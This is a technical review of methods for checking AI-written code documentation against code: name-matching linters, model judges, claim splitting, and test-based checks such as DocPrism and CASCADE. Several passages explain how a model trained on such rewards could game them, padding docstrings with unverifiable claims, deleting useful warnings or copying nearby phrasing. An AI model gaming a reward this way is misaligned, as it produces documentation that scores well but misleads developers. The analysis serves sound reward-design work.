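| Completion, CodeLlama-13B | 0.314 | 1.51 | 131 | 45.04% |

DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B had the highest completeness score, but the judge rated its text less helpful than what GPT-4o mini wrote in a plain chat. A docstring can therefore have all the expected sections but contain little useful information. DocAgent also leads on completeness partly because its prompts specify which sections to write and one of its agents reviews each draft for completeness.

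Parameter descriptions were a weak point for most systems, and even the best averaged only 2.71 out of 5. Static checks are most reliable for parameters, but they match the names and don't assess the descriptions.

The paper's column of "verified" names can't be right, because for two systems it exceeds the number of names extracted. The mistake is probably in that column rather than in the existence ratios, which correspond to whole numbers of names (292 of 305 for the best system, for instance). The paper also says the completion tool's ratio of 45.04% means that nearly half of its references might be incorrect, but the figure implies that more than half were.

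The ratio is a kind of precision, and no measure of recall accompanies it. Going by the percentages, DocAgent with CodeLlama-34B mentioned 529 real components and 71 that the check couldn't find, while the GPT-4o mini version mentioned 292 and 13. The GPT-4o mini version has the higher ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure whether the other version's extra 237 real references helped readers. It might also miss `backoff`, since parameters aren't on the list of things the model extracts.

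DocAgent may reduce invented names by documenting each component only after the components it depends on. It would describe `_get` before `fetch`, for example, and could use that description when explaining the timeout. On a sample of 50 components, using a random order instead lowered the existence ratio from 94.64% to 86.75% with GPT-4o mini and from 87.76% to 83.06% with CodeLlama-34B. All these models are several generations old, so the ratios are a poor guide to how often current models invent names.

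### Tracing names from a summary to the code

Finding a name in the code shows only that it exists. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) also checks how the text describes it. Its Entity Tracing Framework starts from a single Java method and a summary of it. A parser lists the names in the code, a language model lists the names in the summary, and string matching pairs them up. The framework treats any name in the summary without a match as ungrounded. For each matched name, a model checks whether the sentences that mention it describe it correctly.

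To test this, they built an early dataset of summaries with errors that models had made on their own. Seven models wrote the summaries, and eight annotators with Java experience checked them, initially spending at least 30 minutes on each. The final set has 411 summaries, 130 of which describe at least one name wrongly. It also has 9,933 samples that pair a name with the sentences about it. The annotators marked 9,024 as correct and 303 as incorrect. In the other 606, the sentences weren't about the name.

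The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the correct and incorrect classes. With GPT-4o as the checking model, the framework scored 0.73 at identifying summaries with errors. When GPT-4o looked for errors directly, given only the code and summary, it scored 0.28. That is worse than flagging no summaries, which would score about 0.41 on this dataset, and only slightly better than flagging all of them, which would score about 0.24.

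GPT-4o scored 0.61 at the level of individual names. Only about 3% of the relevant samples are errors, and a program that marked every description as correct would score about 0.49. So the framework was much better at finding a suspicious summary than at finding the faulty description inside it. The name-level score matters more for a reward that should penalise particular mistakes.

When Maharaj and colleagues tried CodeLlama-7B for extracting names from summaries, 35.68% of the names it listed were fabricated, compared with 0.15% for Llama3-70B. They therefore discard any name that doesn't occur in the summary. A reward needs the same filter, or it will penalise a docstring for a name that the extraction model made up.

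DocAgent's evaluation, published the following year, extended the lookup from one method to a whole repository but left out the check on what the text says about each name. Its helpfulness judge is given the code, but it rates qualities such as clarity and depth.

### Where name matching goes wrong

Some correct docstrings fail a static check because a valid name doesn't appear where the parser looks for it. Suppose the signature were `fetch(url, **options)`, which accepts any named argument, and the function passed those arguments to a helper with a `backoff` parameter. The docstring's `backoff` entry would then be correct even though the name isn't in the signature.

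Linters treat such signatures differently. According to docvet's *extra param in docstring*, docvet leaves `*args` and `**kwargs` out of its comparison by default and reports a docstring that documents them. Pydoclint includes them, so the same docstring can pass one linter and fail the other. Ruff had a related bug involving `Unpack`, an annotation that declares which keyword arguments a function accepts. Its D417 rule wrongly reported parameters with this annotation as undocumented until a code change, *Suppress `D417` for parameters with `Unpack` annotations*, fixed it.

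Python programs can also create attributes while they run. A settings object might copy every key from a configuration file, so `settings.timeout` works even though no line of code defines it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis gives DocAgent a limited view of such dynamic behaviour.

Re-exports can also make a check reject a correct name. A package called `netkit` might define `fetch` in a private file, `netkit/_client.py`, and import it in `netkit/__init__.py` so that users can write `netkit.fetch`. A check that looks for a definition at that exact path won't find one. Matching only the last part of the name fixes this but would also accept `netkit.cache.fetch`, which doesn't exist. A reliable check has to follow the import statements.

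A Python method without a docstring can inherit one from its parent class, and Ruff can't distinguish this from a real omission. Diamond Light Source's *Check docs for style* gives this as the reason for leaving Ruff's docstring checks off by default.

External libraries are harder to check, because the repository doesn't contain their code. DocAgent's evaluation skips names from common libraries, so it doesn't penalise an invented function in one of them. Maharaj and colleagues found that when a method called a library whose code wasn't in the input, the checking models often labelled false descriptions as correct because they inferred the library's behaviour from its name. Their human annotators also found these cases ambiguous. Installing and parsing the right version of each library would help with the names, but would take extra work.

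A function can pass on an exception that it doesn't explicitly raise. Astral's *docstring-extraneous-exception (DOC502)* gives the example of a function that divides distance by time. Its docstring correctly warns of a `ZeroDivisionError`, but the rule flags the warning because the body has no `raise` statement. Astral lists this under known issues. In `fetch`, the exception from a refused connection reaches the caller in the same way. This rule shouldn't be part of a reward, because a docstring that mentioned that exception would be more useful but could score lower.

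A check that goes beyond the fixed sections can mistake ordinary words for code. Maharaj and colleagues mention "list", "while" and "if", which can be either code or plain English. The `fetch` docstring opens with "Fetch the URL", so a search that ignored capitals would count `url` as documented and raise recall from 2/3 to 1. Matching can also be too strict and miss the Java type `PreparedStatement` when it appears in a summary as "prepared statement".

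Many of these failures come from forcing a yes-or-no answer. If a signature is fully parsed and has no `**kwargs`, a name that the program can't find in it is invented, and a reward can safely penalise it. In the other cases, returning "unknown" and leaving the name to another check is safer.

### Real names with false descriptions

Even a perfect static check would miss the errors that cause most of the harm in the `fetch` docstring. Suppose a model deletes the `backoff` entry, adds one for `url`, and adds a "Raises" section that lists `TimeoutError`. Precision and recall are now both 1, every required section is present, and every name is real. But claims 2 and 5, about the meaning of `retries` and the return of `None`, are still false. The docstring now also contradicts itself, because its "Raises" section lists the error that claim 5 rules out.

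Maharaj and colleagues found a case where a model summarized `getJobID`, a Java method that takes a job name and always returns -1. The summary said the method connects to a database and looks up the job's ID. The method name and parameter were real, but the model had apparently guessed the rest from them. Claim 2 is a milder case of the same mistake.

Such errors were also far more common than fabrications in the DoGBench audit. To catch claim 2, a checker has to work out what `range(retries)` does and compare that with the meaning of the whole sentence.

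## Model judges that read the documentation and the code

A language model can attempt this comparison if its prompt contains both the docstring and the code. The simplest approach is to have the model give the whole docstring one score, and a more demanding one is to have it judge each claim.

### One mark for the whole text

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, compared models with people as judges of code summaries. They used 99 long Java functions and 99 long Python functions from a code-generation benchmark. Each function had a summary by its developer, and five models (three sizes of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) each wrote another for it. Excluding a few empty outputs, there were 1,163 summaries. Nine people split the rating so that each summary got three human ratings, and then the same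 five models rated all the summaries.

People and models used a scale from 1 to 5 for three criteria. Content adequacy is how much of the information in the code the summary covers, conciseness is whether it contains unnecessary information, and fluency and understandability is how easy it is to read. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

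Here $D_o$ is the disagreement among the ratings and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For content adequacy, alpha among the human raters was 0.81 in Java and 0.69 in Python. For the other two criteria, it was between 0.56 and 0.62. People apparently agree more about what a summary covers, which they can check against the code, than about whether it is short enough or easy to read.

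GPT-4-turbo came closest to the human ratings. Crupi and colleagues call its agreement moderate, which means 0.41 to 0.60 on their scale. Smaller models did much worse, and three DeepSeek Coder models gave no verdict on more than half of the summaries.

Like CodeDoc's criteria, these three don't measure whether the text is true, so even good agreement wouldn't show that a judge can catch the errors in the `fetch` docstring.

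Another experiment in the same paper tests something closer to faithfulness. The judges read a written description and a function, and decided whether the function did what the description required. Their answers were checked against test results. GPT-4-turbo was again the best overall, but it accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests. In Python it made the opposite mistake more often, accepting only 46% of the functions that passed. A judge that misses so many mismatches when the code is wrong will probably also miss many when the description is wrong.

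Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, are more optimistic, although mostly about other tasks. They scored 450 model responses by hand, 150 each for translating code between programming languages, generating code and summarising it. The best automatic judges were large models that wrote out a score. For translation, their scores correlated with the human ones at up to 0.81, compared with 0.34 for ChrF++, a text-overlap metric. For generation, the figures were 0.69 and 0.65. Wang and colleagues claim near-human performance for these two tasks only and stress that the results depend heavily on the task, so the high correlations are weak evidence about documentation.

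### Biases that a reward would pick up

Wang and colleagues also asked judges to choose the better of two responses. The judges often changed their choice when they saw the same responses in the opposite order. A reward based on comparing pairs of drafts would need each pair judged in both orders. Scoring each draft separately avoids the effect of order.

Self-bias is a model's tendency to score its own text higher than it deserves. Crupi and colleagues designed a test for it that anyone building a reward can copy. They compare the scores a judge gives its own text with the scores it gives text from other models, from models outside its family, and from human writers. They measure each gap with Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than one from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. They treat absolute values below 0.148 as negligible.

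A judge that scores its own text above other models' text isn't necessarily biased, because its text may be better. Human ratings of the same texts can show whether the judge's text is better. The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the writer. In the DocAgent evaluation, GPT-4o rated text written by GPT-4o mini, which is from the same family. The risk of bias is greater in training than in a one-off comparison, because training can repeatedly shift the writing model towards phrasing that the judge scores highly.

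### Splitting the text into claims

Claim-by-claim judging shows which statement is wrong, at the cost of more model calls. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, describe such a procedure as part of their evaluation of MemDocAgent, a system that documents whole repositories. It has four steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The procedure drops headings, directory trees, code blocks and diagrams. GPT-4o-mini then breaks the remaining sentences into atomic claims.
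2. **Retrieve the code.** For a function or class, the judge receives its source and the source of the components it depends on. For a module, it receives all the components in the module. For a description of the whole repository, a program looks up the names in each claim in an index and fetches the matching files.
3. **Label each claim.** Claude Haiku 4.5 labels it consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant.
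4. **Aggregate the labels.**

If $C$, $I$ and $N$ are the numbers of consistent, inconsistent and irrelevant claims, the scores are

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{C}{C+I} \qquad \text{relevance} = \frac{C+I}{C+I+N}$$

and truthfulness is the product of the two. The retrieval rule matters for `fetch`, because claim 3, about the timeout, depends on the body of `_get`. With that code in the prompt, a perfect judge would find claims 1 and 3 consistent with the code and claims 2, 4 and 5 inconsistent.

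When GPT-5-mini wrote the descriptions of functions and classes, MemDocAgent scored 0.974 for truthfulness, compared with 0.850 for RepoAgent and 0.831 for DocAgent. MemDocAgent's writing model scores its own drafts for consistency with the code, which is close to what the truthfulness score measures, and revises those that fall short. This may explain part of its lead.

*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, tests whether judging a summary in finer detail brings scores closer to human ones. It splits the summary into sentences and asks a model four yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions cover wrong names, wrong types, wrong descriptions of behaviour, and content that is irrelevant or that the code can't confirm. The score is the share of questions on which the judge finds no fault.

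These questions came from an examination of 300 summaries of real functions, written by three models. Of the faults found, 35% were wrong descriptions of behaviour, 33% were irrelevant or unconfirmed content, 15% were wrong types and 14% were wrong names. As in the DoGBench audit, a check of names would miss most faults.

The test set covers 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings, averaged over three coefficients. All methods used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. G-Eval is a whole-text method that prompts the model for evaluation steps and averages several scores.

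| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, function only | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval, with dependencies | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree, function only | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree, with dependencies | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Without the dependencies, judging sentence by sentence made almost no difference in Python. Both changes together raised the correlation by about 0.06 in Python and 0.07 in Java. FActScore, which splits text more finely, into atomic facts, but asks only one question about each, had a correlation of 0.391 in Python, slightly below G-Eval. The dependencies and the specific questions seem to matter at least as much as the splitting.

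Sentence-level judging was also less sensitive to prompt wording. When Bae and colleagues reworded the prompt for the Java summaries, agreement between the repeated runs was 0.40 for G-Eval and 0.73 for ReFEree. This stability is useful in a reward because the ranking of drafts shouldn't depend on how the instructions are phrased.

The choice of judge model mattered more than the method. On Python code, G-Eval's correlation ranged from 0.145 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.400 with GPT-4.1-mini. None of these papers tests the strongest models of 2026, and current judges are probably better than the ones tested.

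These results warrant caution for two reasons. ChatGPT wrote the test summaries with at least one deliberate error in each, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The scoring formula is also lenient. If each of the six claims about `fetch` counts as a sentence, the judge answers 24 questions. If claims 2, 4, 5 and 6 each fail one question, the docstring scores 20/24, or 0.83, although half its claims are false. A reward should fail a whole claim when any question exposes an error.

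### The claim that the code cannot settle

The sixth claim about `fetch`, that callers should use it only for idempotent requests, fits none of MemDocAgent's three labels well. It is relevant, but the code neither supports nor contradicts it. The closest label is "irrelevant", which the evaluation also uses for content that the judge can't verify.

The separate relevance score might suggest that such a claim leaves the factual part of the measure alone. But multiplying the two formulas gives

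$$\text{truthfulness} = \frac{C}{C+I} \times \frac{C+I}{C+I+N} = \frac{C}{C+I+N}$$

so an unsettled claim lowers the final score exactly as much as a false one. Other treatments give the same docstring different scores:

| Treatment of claim 6 | Calculation | Score | Score if the writer deletes claim 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as false | 2/6 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Left out of the fraction | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
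| Earns half credit | 2.5/6 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Counts as true | 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The last column matters most in training. If unsettled claims count as false, a model learns to delete warnings like this one, which may be the most useful sentence in the docstring for someone placing orders over a slow network. If they count as true, the model learns to add statements that nobody can check. Adding fifteen such statements would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.86 (18/21) without fixing any of the three errors.

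Leaving unsettled claims out of the fraction is the safest of these choices, as long as the evaluation also reports how many there are. A model could still invent a maintainer's intention without lowering its score, so the reward needs another way to handle unsettled claims.

MemDocAgent also has this problem while it writes. Before accepting a draft, it extracts the claims that mention components it has already documented. A small model then checks whether any approved description of those components implies each claim. If none does, MemDocAgent counts the claim as a conflict, even when the descriptions don't cover the point.

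While documenting PySnooper, a debugging library, the system wrote in a draft that PySnooper has no command-line commands because it is a library. The check reported a conflict between this statement and a sentence describing the library's tracing and variable inspection, although the two are compatible. In another case, the writing model wrote that its description "isn't completely wrong" but reworded it anyway to satisfy the check.

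Such cases rarely blocked a document permanently, as only 0.08% of components ended below the required score. In a sample of 50 documents, the system's pass-or-fail decisions matched human labels 94% of the time. Bae and colleagues inspected 29 documents that never passed and found no critical factual errors. Eighteen of them failed only because their wording differed too much from the description of a neighbouring component. A reward with the same rule would teach a model to copy the phrasing of nearby documentation.

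### When the judge treats abstraction as an error

A judge that looks for mismatches can also find far too many. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-70B documented functions from popular projects and asked it to identify any inconsistencies. It flagged 90% to 95% of the functions, depending on the programming language. GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% with a more detailed prompt.

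In a sample of 52 Python functions that two researchers had labelled by hand, only about six had documentation that contradicted the code. In the same sample, 72% of the model's objections were that the documentation left out details of the code.

Good documentation always leaves things out. In Tesseract, a text-recognition program, a C++ function returns the item at a given position in a list. It first moves an iterator to the start of the list, and the model flagged the comment for not mentioning this, although a caller doesn't need to know it. A judge that penalised every such omission would give its best score to a docstring that described the loop in `fetch` line by line.

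Xu and colleagues sort the objections into three types:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-promise | The documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks | A pandas comment describes storing a value after every successful evaluation, but the function only sets a mode and clears a list |
| Direct mismatch | The documentation and the code conflict | A comment in Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web interfaces, gives the result as the highest index plus one, but the code doesn't add one |
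| Under-promise | The code does something that the documentation omits | The iterator in Tesseract |

The goal is to report over-promises and direct mismatches and discard under-promises. When the prompt defined these types and told the model not to report omissions, the model flagged 98% of the 52 functions. Omissions fell to 28% of its objections, but only 10% of all the objections were correct. Most of the objections were about other things, so abstraction explains only part of the false alarms.

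DocPrism lets the model report omissions instead of forbidding it to. The model fills in a form with eight fields, starting with one summary of the documentation and one of the code. For each type of inconsistency, the form then has a yes-or-no question and a field for the relevant snippets and an explanation. An ordinary program deletes the answers about omissions and reports the rest. Each question appears immediately before its answer, so the model doesn't have to rely on definitions from earlier in the prompt.

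The researchers compared this with simpler versions on the 52 labelled functions:

| Version | Functions flagged | Precision | F1 | Omissions among the objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 94% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 72% |
| Model told not to report omissions | 98% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 28% |
| Model labels each objection, program deletes omissions | 48% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 27% |
| As above, with summaries first | 39% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 50% |
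| DocPrism | 14% | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0% |

When the model had to label its own objections, deleting the omissions afterwards helped only moderately, because the model had labeled some omissions as direct mismatches. The separate questions produced most of the gain in precision.

The paper's abstract reports a flag rate that falls from 98% to 14% and an F1 score that rises from 0.22 to 0.77, but the two starting figures come from different prompts, as the table shows. The sample is also very small. DocPrism's results correspond to five correct flags, two false alarms and one miss. These counts give a recall of 0.83, which fits the reported F1 score, unlike the printed recall of 0.71. One more miss would have lowered recall to 0.67.

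The evidence that the flag rate fell is stronger. DocPrism was tested on 1,991 functions in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java, and flagged 14% to 19% of them, depending on the language. With GPT-4.1 instead of Llama, it flagged 17% to 24%.

Deleting the omissions makes the report short enough for developers to read. A reward could instead count them under the completeness criteria, since some omissions matter. For example, the `fetch` docstring leaves out the waits between attempts, which a caller with a strict time limit would want to know about. The faithfulness score should be the same whether the omissions are deleted or kept.

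### How often human documentation contradicts the code

The larger dataset also gives an estimate of how reliable human documentation is. Xu and colleagues chose five of the most popular and actively maintained GitHub projects in each language and sampled about 100 documented functions from each project. They then spent 5 to 15 minutes checking each function that DocPrism flagged. Of the 337 flagged functions, 211 had a real contradiction, a precision of 0.63.

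The 211 confirmed cases make up 11% of all the functions. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because they didn't look for contradictions that DocPrism had missed. But the figure depends on their labels, most of which came from one person. When two researchers independently labelled 200 flagged functions, their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The six or so cases among the 52 fully labelled functions give a similar rate of about 12%, but a sample that small is compatible with rates from roughly 5% to 23%.

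Most of the confirmed inconsistencies concerned behaviour. In 47%, the documentation described something that the code did differently, and in 30% it described a feature that the code didn't have. Mismatched parameters made up only 7%.

A reward based on similarity to human documentation would therefore compare drafts for at least a tenth of these functions with references that conflict with the code in at least one place. These projects were popular and actively maintained, so the rate may well be higher elsewhere, as it was in the audit of Java comments.

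A contradiction between a comment and the code doesn't show which one is wrong. The Hoppscotch function may have an outdated comment, or its author may have forgotten to add 1 to the index. A faithfulness reward has to use the code as the standard because callers get what the code does, so it will reward documentation that accurately describes a bug.

Human documentation can mislead a judge as well as a writer. C4RLLaMA, a model that detects outdated Java comments, was trained on a dataset built automatically from successive versions of projects. Each example pairs an old comment with newer code, and is labeled inconsistent if the developers changed the comment along with the code, or consistent if they changed only the code. When people checked a sample, they found that 26% to 28% of the "inconsistent" labels and 8% to 12% of the "consistent" ones were wrong.

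Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA and DocPrism on this dataset and on 500 Java functions with their current documentation. They counted a flag as correct only if the tool had found a real inconsistency.

| Tool | Precision on the constructed pairs | Precision on current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| C4RLLaMA | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| DocPrism | 0.78 | 0.58 |

C4RLLaMA flagged all 500 real functions. Used as a reward, it would have given every draft the same score, so the model being trained would have learned nothing from it. Anyone choosing a judge should test it on documentation from real projects. This also applies to ReFEree, whose test set consists of planted errors.

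### Where the judges still go wrong

DocPrism raised 256 false alarms in the large dataset. The researchers attributed 35% of them to missing information about a function that the code called. For example, one Python function prints the output of `info()`, and its docstring correctly describes that output as bug information. The model couldn't see inside `info()`, so it reported that the connection was unclear.

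Retrieving the called functions, as ReFEree and MemDocAgent do, should prevent many of these errors. ReFEree stops after one level of dependencies because earlier research found that going further added noise. For `fetch`, one level is enough if `_get` applies the timeout itself, but if `_get` passed the number to another function, the judge would again have to guess what it meant.

Faulty reasoning about the documentation or the code caused another 48% of the wrong objections. In some of these, the model treated advice to callers as a feature that the function should implement. For example, a comment in Tesseract describes a routine as meant to work with another called `KDWalk`, and the model objected that the routine contained no code for this. A judge could easily make the same mistake with the sixth claim about `fetch` and call it contradicted because the function never checks whether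 a request is idempotent.

In a further 7% of cases, the model interpreted the documentation and the code correctly but failed to match them. For example, the documentation for a function in n8n, an automation tool, describes expiring the current client. The code does this by setting the client to `undefined`, which the model didn't count as expiring it. The remaining 10% were omissions that the filter had missed.

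These false alarms affected about 7% of the functions in which the researchers hadn't confirmed a contradiction. They occur in docstrings that summarise, rely on other functions or advise the caller. A model can therefore avoid them by writing plainer and less useful text, whereas random errors at the same rate would mostly add noise to training.

Missed errors are harder to study, because DocPrism's large evaluation checked only the flagged functions. The most worrying are misreadings that the writer and the judge share. The parameter name that makes claim 2 an easy mistake for a writer could also mislead a judge trained on similar code, which would then approve the claim without working through `range(retries)`. A judge from another model family may help, but both families have learned from much the same public code. Having several judges vote doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

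Human labels don't always reveal these cases either. For ReFEree's test set, three models voted on each label before three people reviewed it. If all three models had misread a function, the reviewers would have started from the wrong answer. A judge is more likely to detect the problem with claim 2 if it is prompted to count how many times `fetch` calls `_get` when `retries` is 3. Running the code would show the actual number.

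How a program divides the text can also change the result. The "Returns" entry of the `fetch` docstring combines a true statement, that the function returns the response, with a false one about `None`. A judge that works on whole sentences has to reject the true statement along with the false one.

Finer splitting creates a different problem, because it can raise the score of an unchanged docstring. Claim 1 can be split into two claims, that the function fetches the URL and that it returns the response, and claim 3 into two more, that the timeout is in seconds and that it applies to each attempt. The docstring then has four supported claims and three contradicted ones, and its consistency rises from 0.40 to 0.57. Deducting a fixed amount for each contradiction would avoid this, but only if the program merges duplicates. DocPrism, for example, sometimes listed the same inconsistency both as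 an over-promise and as a direct mismatch.

Splitting can even turn a false claim into a true one. If the extraction step reduces claim 5 to "the function can return `None`", a judge should accept it, because `fetch` does return `None` when `retries` is 0. The original error is in the condition, so each extracted claim has to keep its conditions from the original sentence.

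## Testing what the documentation says by running the code

A judge can misread `range(retries)`, so it is more reliable to run `fetch` and count the calls. Document testing applies this idea to a whole docstring. A language model reads the docstring and the function's signature, but not the body, and writes tests for the behaviour the docstring describes. A program then runs the tests on the real code, and each failure counts against the docstring.

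### Two tests for `fetch`

The model starts by rewriting the docstring as conditions and results. Claim 2 becomes "when `retries` is 1 and the first attempt times out, `fetch` tries once more". Claim 5 becomes "when every attempt fails, `fetch` returns `None`". Each statement then becomes a test:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import client   # the file that contains fetch

URL = "http://example.test"

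@patch("client.time.sleep")
@patch("client._get")
def test_one_attempt_after_the_first(get, sleep):
    get.side_effect = [TimeoutError, "response"]
    assert client.fetch(URL, retries=1) == "response"

@patch("client.time.sleep")
@patch("client._get")
def test_none_if_all_attempts_fail(get, sleep):
    get.side_effect = TimeoutError
    assert client.fetch(URL, retries=3) is None
```

The `patch` lines replace `_get` with a stand-in, so the tests need no network, and `time.sleep` with a version that returns immediately.

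In the first test, the stand-in times out once and then returns a response. According to the docstring, `fetch` should return this response, because `retries=1` allows one attempt after the first. The code makes only one attempt and raises `TimeoutError`. In the second test, every call times out. According to the docstring, `fetch` should return `None`, but it raises `TimeoutError` after the third call.

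Both tests fail, and each failure identifies a false claim and provides inputs that anyone can rerun. But neither the docstring nor the signature mentions `_get`, so a model that saw only those two couldn't have written these tests. It would also need an existing test that replaces `_get`, or a local server set up to stall.

### The first study of document testing

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) proposed document testing in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* and tried it on Java. An earlier tool, @tComment (2012), used randomly generated tests to check comments, but only their statements about null inputs.

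They first measured how often generated comments are wrong. They took 180 public methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and had three models write a comment for each. One researcher compared all 540 comments with the code, the methods it called and the original human comment. A comment counted as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, compared with about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. A second researcher labelled a subset, and the first researcher's labels matched the final agreed labels in 87% of those cases.

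They then checked whether nine existing signals could predict which comments were accurate, using 141 GPT-3.5 comments that they could label with confidence. The signals included BLEU, SentenceBERT, trained inconsistency detectors and asking GPT-3.5. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy, and the smallest p-value was 0.156. A sample of 141 may be too small to detect a weak relationship, and GPT-3.5 was a poor judge by current standards. The SentenceBERT result is still notable, because it compared each comment with a human-written one and had correlated well with perceived similarity in earlier research.

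Kang and colleagues sorted the errors into four types. Some comments misstated the developer's intent, and some referred to methods that didn't exist. The two more common types were false descriptions of the methods being called and of the visible code. Running the code can often expose these two types. For example, one comment said a method would throw a `MathException` if a parameter wasn't positive, but the method returned `NaN` (Java's "not a number" value), which is claim 5 in reverse.

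The system gives GPT-3.5 the comment, the method signature, the class name, its constructors and some existing tests that show how to set up the class. Automatically generated tests worked about as well as human-written ones as setup examples. The model lists properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]" and writes three tests for each. The system ignores tests that don't compile when it judges the comment.

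The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and $p_2$ the chance if it is inaccurate. A pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by $p_1/p_2$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$. Taking logarithms and rescaling gives a score for $n_p$ passes and $n_f$ failures:

$$\text{score} = n_p - w\,n_f \qquad w = -\frac{\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}}{\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}}$$

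If 90% of tests pass for accurate comments and 60% for inaccurate ones, $w$ is about 3.4, so one failure cancels more than three passes. (The paper prints the fraction for $w$ upside down, but this doesn't affect the results because the experiments set $w$ directly.) The score worked best with $w$ above 10, where passes mostly just break ties, which makes sense because a single false statement was enough to make a comment inaccurate.

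The formula treats every test as independent evidence, but three tests of the same property tend to fail together. It also uses counts, so if some tests are wrong by chance, a longer accurate docstring collects more failures than a shorter one. A reward based on this score would favour short docstrings even when longer ones are just as accurate.

The score had a ROC-AUC of 0.67 after comments whose errors didn't concern behaviour were excluded. This is the chance that an accurate comment scores higher than an inaccurate one, and guessing would give 0.5. For StarCoder's comments, it was 0.63. One cut-off would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments, along with 28% of the accurate ones.

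Kang and colleagues also report a correlation with accuracy at $p < 10^{-11}$. A value that small is surprising for at most 141 comments and a ROC-AUC of 0.67. It could be because the calculation counted their five repeated runs as separate data, which would overstate the evidence. Either way, the ROC-AUC is the better guide to usefulness, since a p-value measures how unlikely the result is under pure chance. A reward this noisy could still push training in the right direction on average, but it would often rank two drafts wrongly.

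### What a failing test can mean

A failing test shows only that the test and the code disagree. At least four things could be wrong:

| What is wrong | How it could happen with `fetch` |
|---|---|
| The documentation | The docstring promises an attempt after the first, and the code was never meant to make one |
| The code | The maintainers intended `retries` to exclude the first attempt and should have written `range(retries + 1)` |
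| The test | The docstring is correct, but the test expects something it doesn't promise |
| The environment | The test contacts a real server from a machine without network access |

The first two rows produce the same failure. More tests cannot tell them apart, because they differ in what the maintainers intended.

Kang and colleagues found examples of the last two. In one case, a test tried to build a URL from a CSV file that didn't exist, so nearly every test of a correct comment failed. In another, a comment warned that a method was deprecated and might disappear in a future version. The model made up the property that calling the method would have no effect and wrote a test for it, which failed because the method still worked.

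Their score doesn't show which explanation applies to any one failure. It relies only on the assumption that accurate comments lead to more passing tests. But they keep each property next to its test, so a person can check whether the comment described that behaviour. People may not be good at this, however. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and one of its examples is an assertion that checks nothing whenever a function returns false.

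Hiding the code from the test writer should prevent tests that match the code instead of the documentation. If a model reads the body of `fetch` before testing claim 5, it may write a test that expects `TimeoutError`. That test passes, so the false claim goes undetected. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which tests generated from faulty code caught about 14% of faults instead of 25%, because the tests repeated the code's mistakes.

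Some direct evidence supports hiding the code from the model. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write expected results for ten real Java bugs from a plain-language requirement alone. The results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. *AugmenTest* (Khandaker, 2025) also derives expected results from documentation and developer comments without showing the model the code. Ten bugs is a small sample, but the reasoning for hiding the code is sound, and doing so takes little effort.

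### CASCADE: checking the tests against regenerated code

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to detect bad tests. A model lists the testable behaviour in a method's documentation and writes a test for each item. Its input also includes other parts of the class, such as constructors and fields. If the tests don't compile, the model can try to repair them up to three times. If all the tests pass on the original code, CASCADE reports nothing.

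If any test fails, the model writes a new body for the method from its documentation and signature. CASCADE runs the same tests on this new code and compares the results:

| Original code | Regenerated code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No sign of a problem |
| Fail | Fail | The test is probably wrong, so CASCADE ignores it |
| Fail | Pass | The documentation and the original code probably disagree |
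| Pass | Fail | The new code is probably wrong, so CASCADE reports nothing for this method |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if at least one test falls in the third row and none in the fourth. For `fetch`, a model working from the flawed docstring would probably write a loop that makes `retries + 1` attempts and then returns `None`. Both tests above would then pass on the new code and fail on the old code, so CASCADE would report an inconsistency.

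The filter removes most of the failing tests. CASCADE wrote an average of 8.4 tests per method. About 2.4 of them failed on the original code, and 2 of those also failed on the regenerated code. If Kiecker and colleagues are right that a double failure usually means a bad test, most of the failures don't indicate a fault in the documentation.

To build a realistic test set, they read 4,474 commits from 28 Java projects and looked for cases where developers had corrected a false statement in the documentation without changing the code. They found 107 such methods and got 71 to run. The 71 corrected versions serve as consistent examples, and another 743 methods from the same classes are presumed consistent. The documentation errors are real developers' mistakes, unlike the planted errors in ReFEree's test set.

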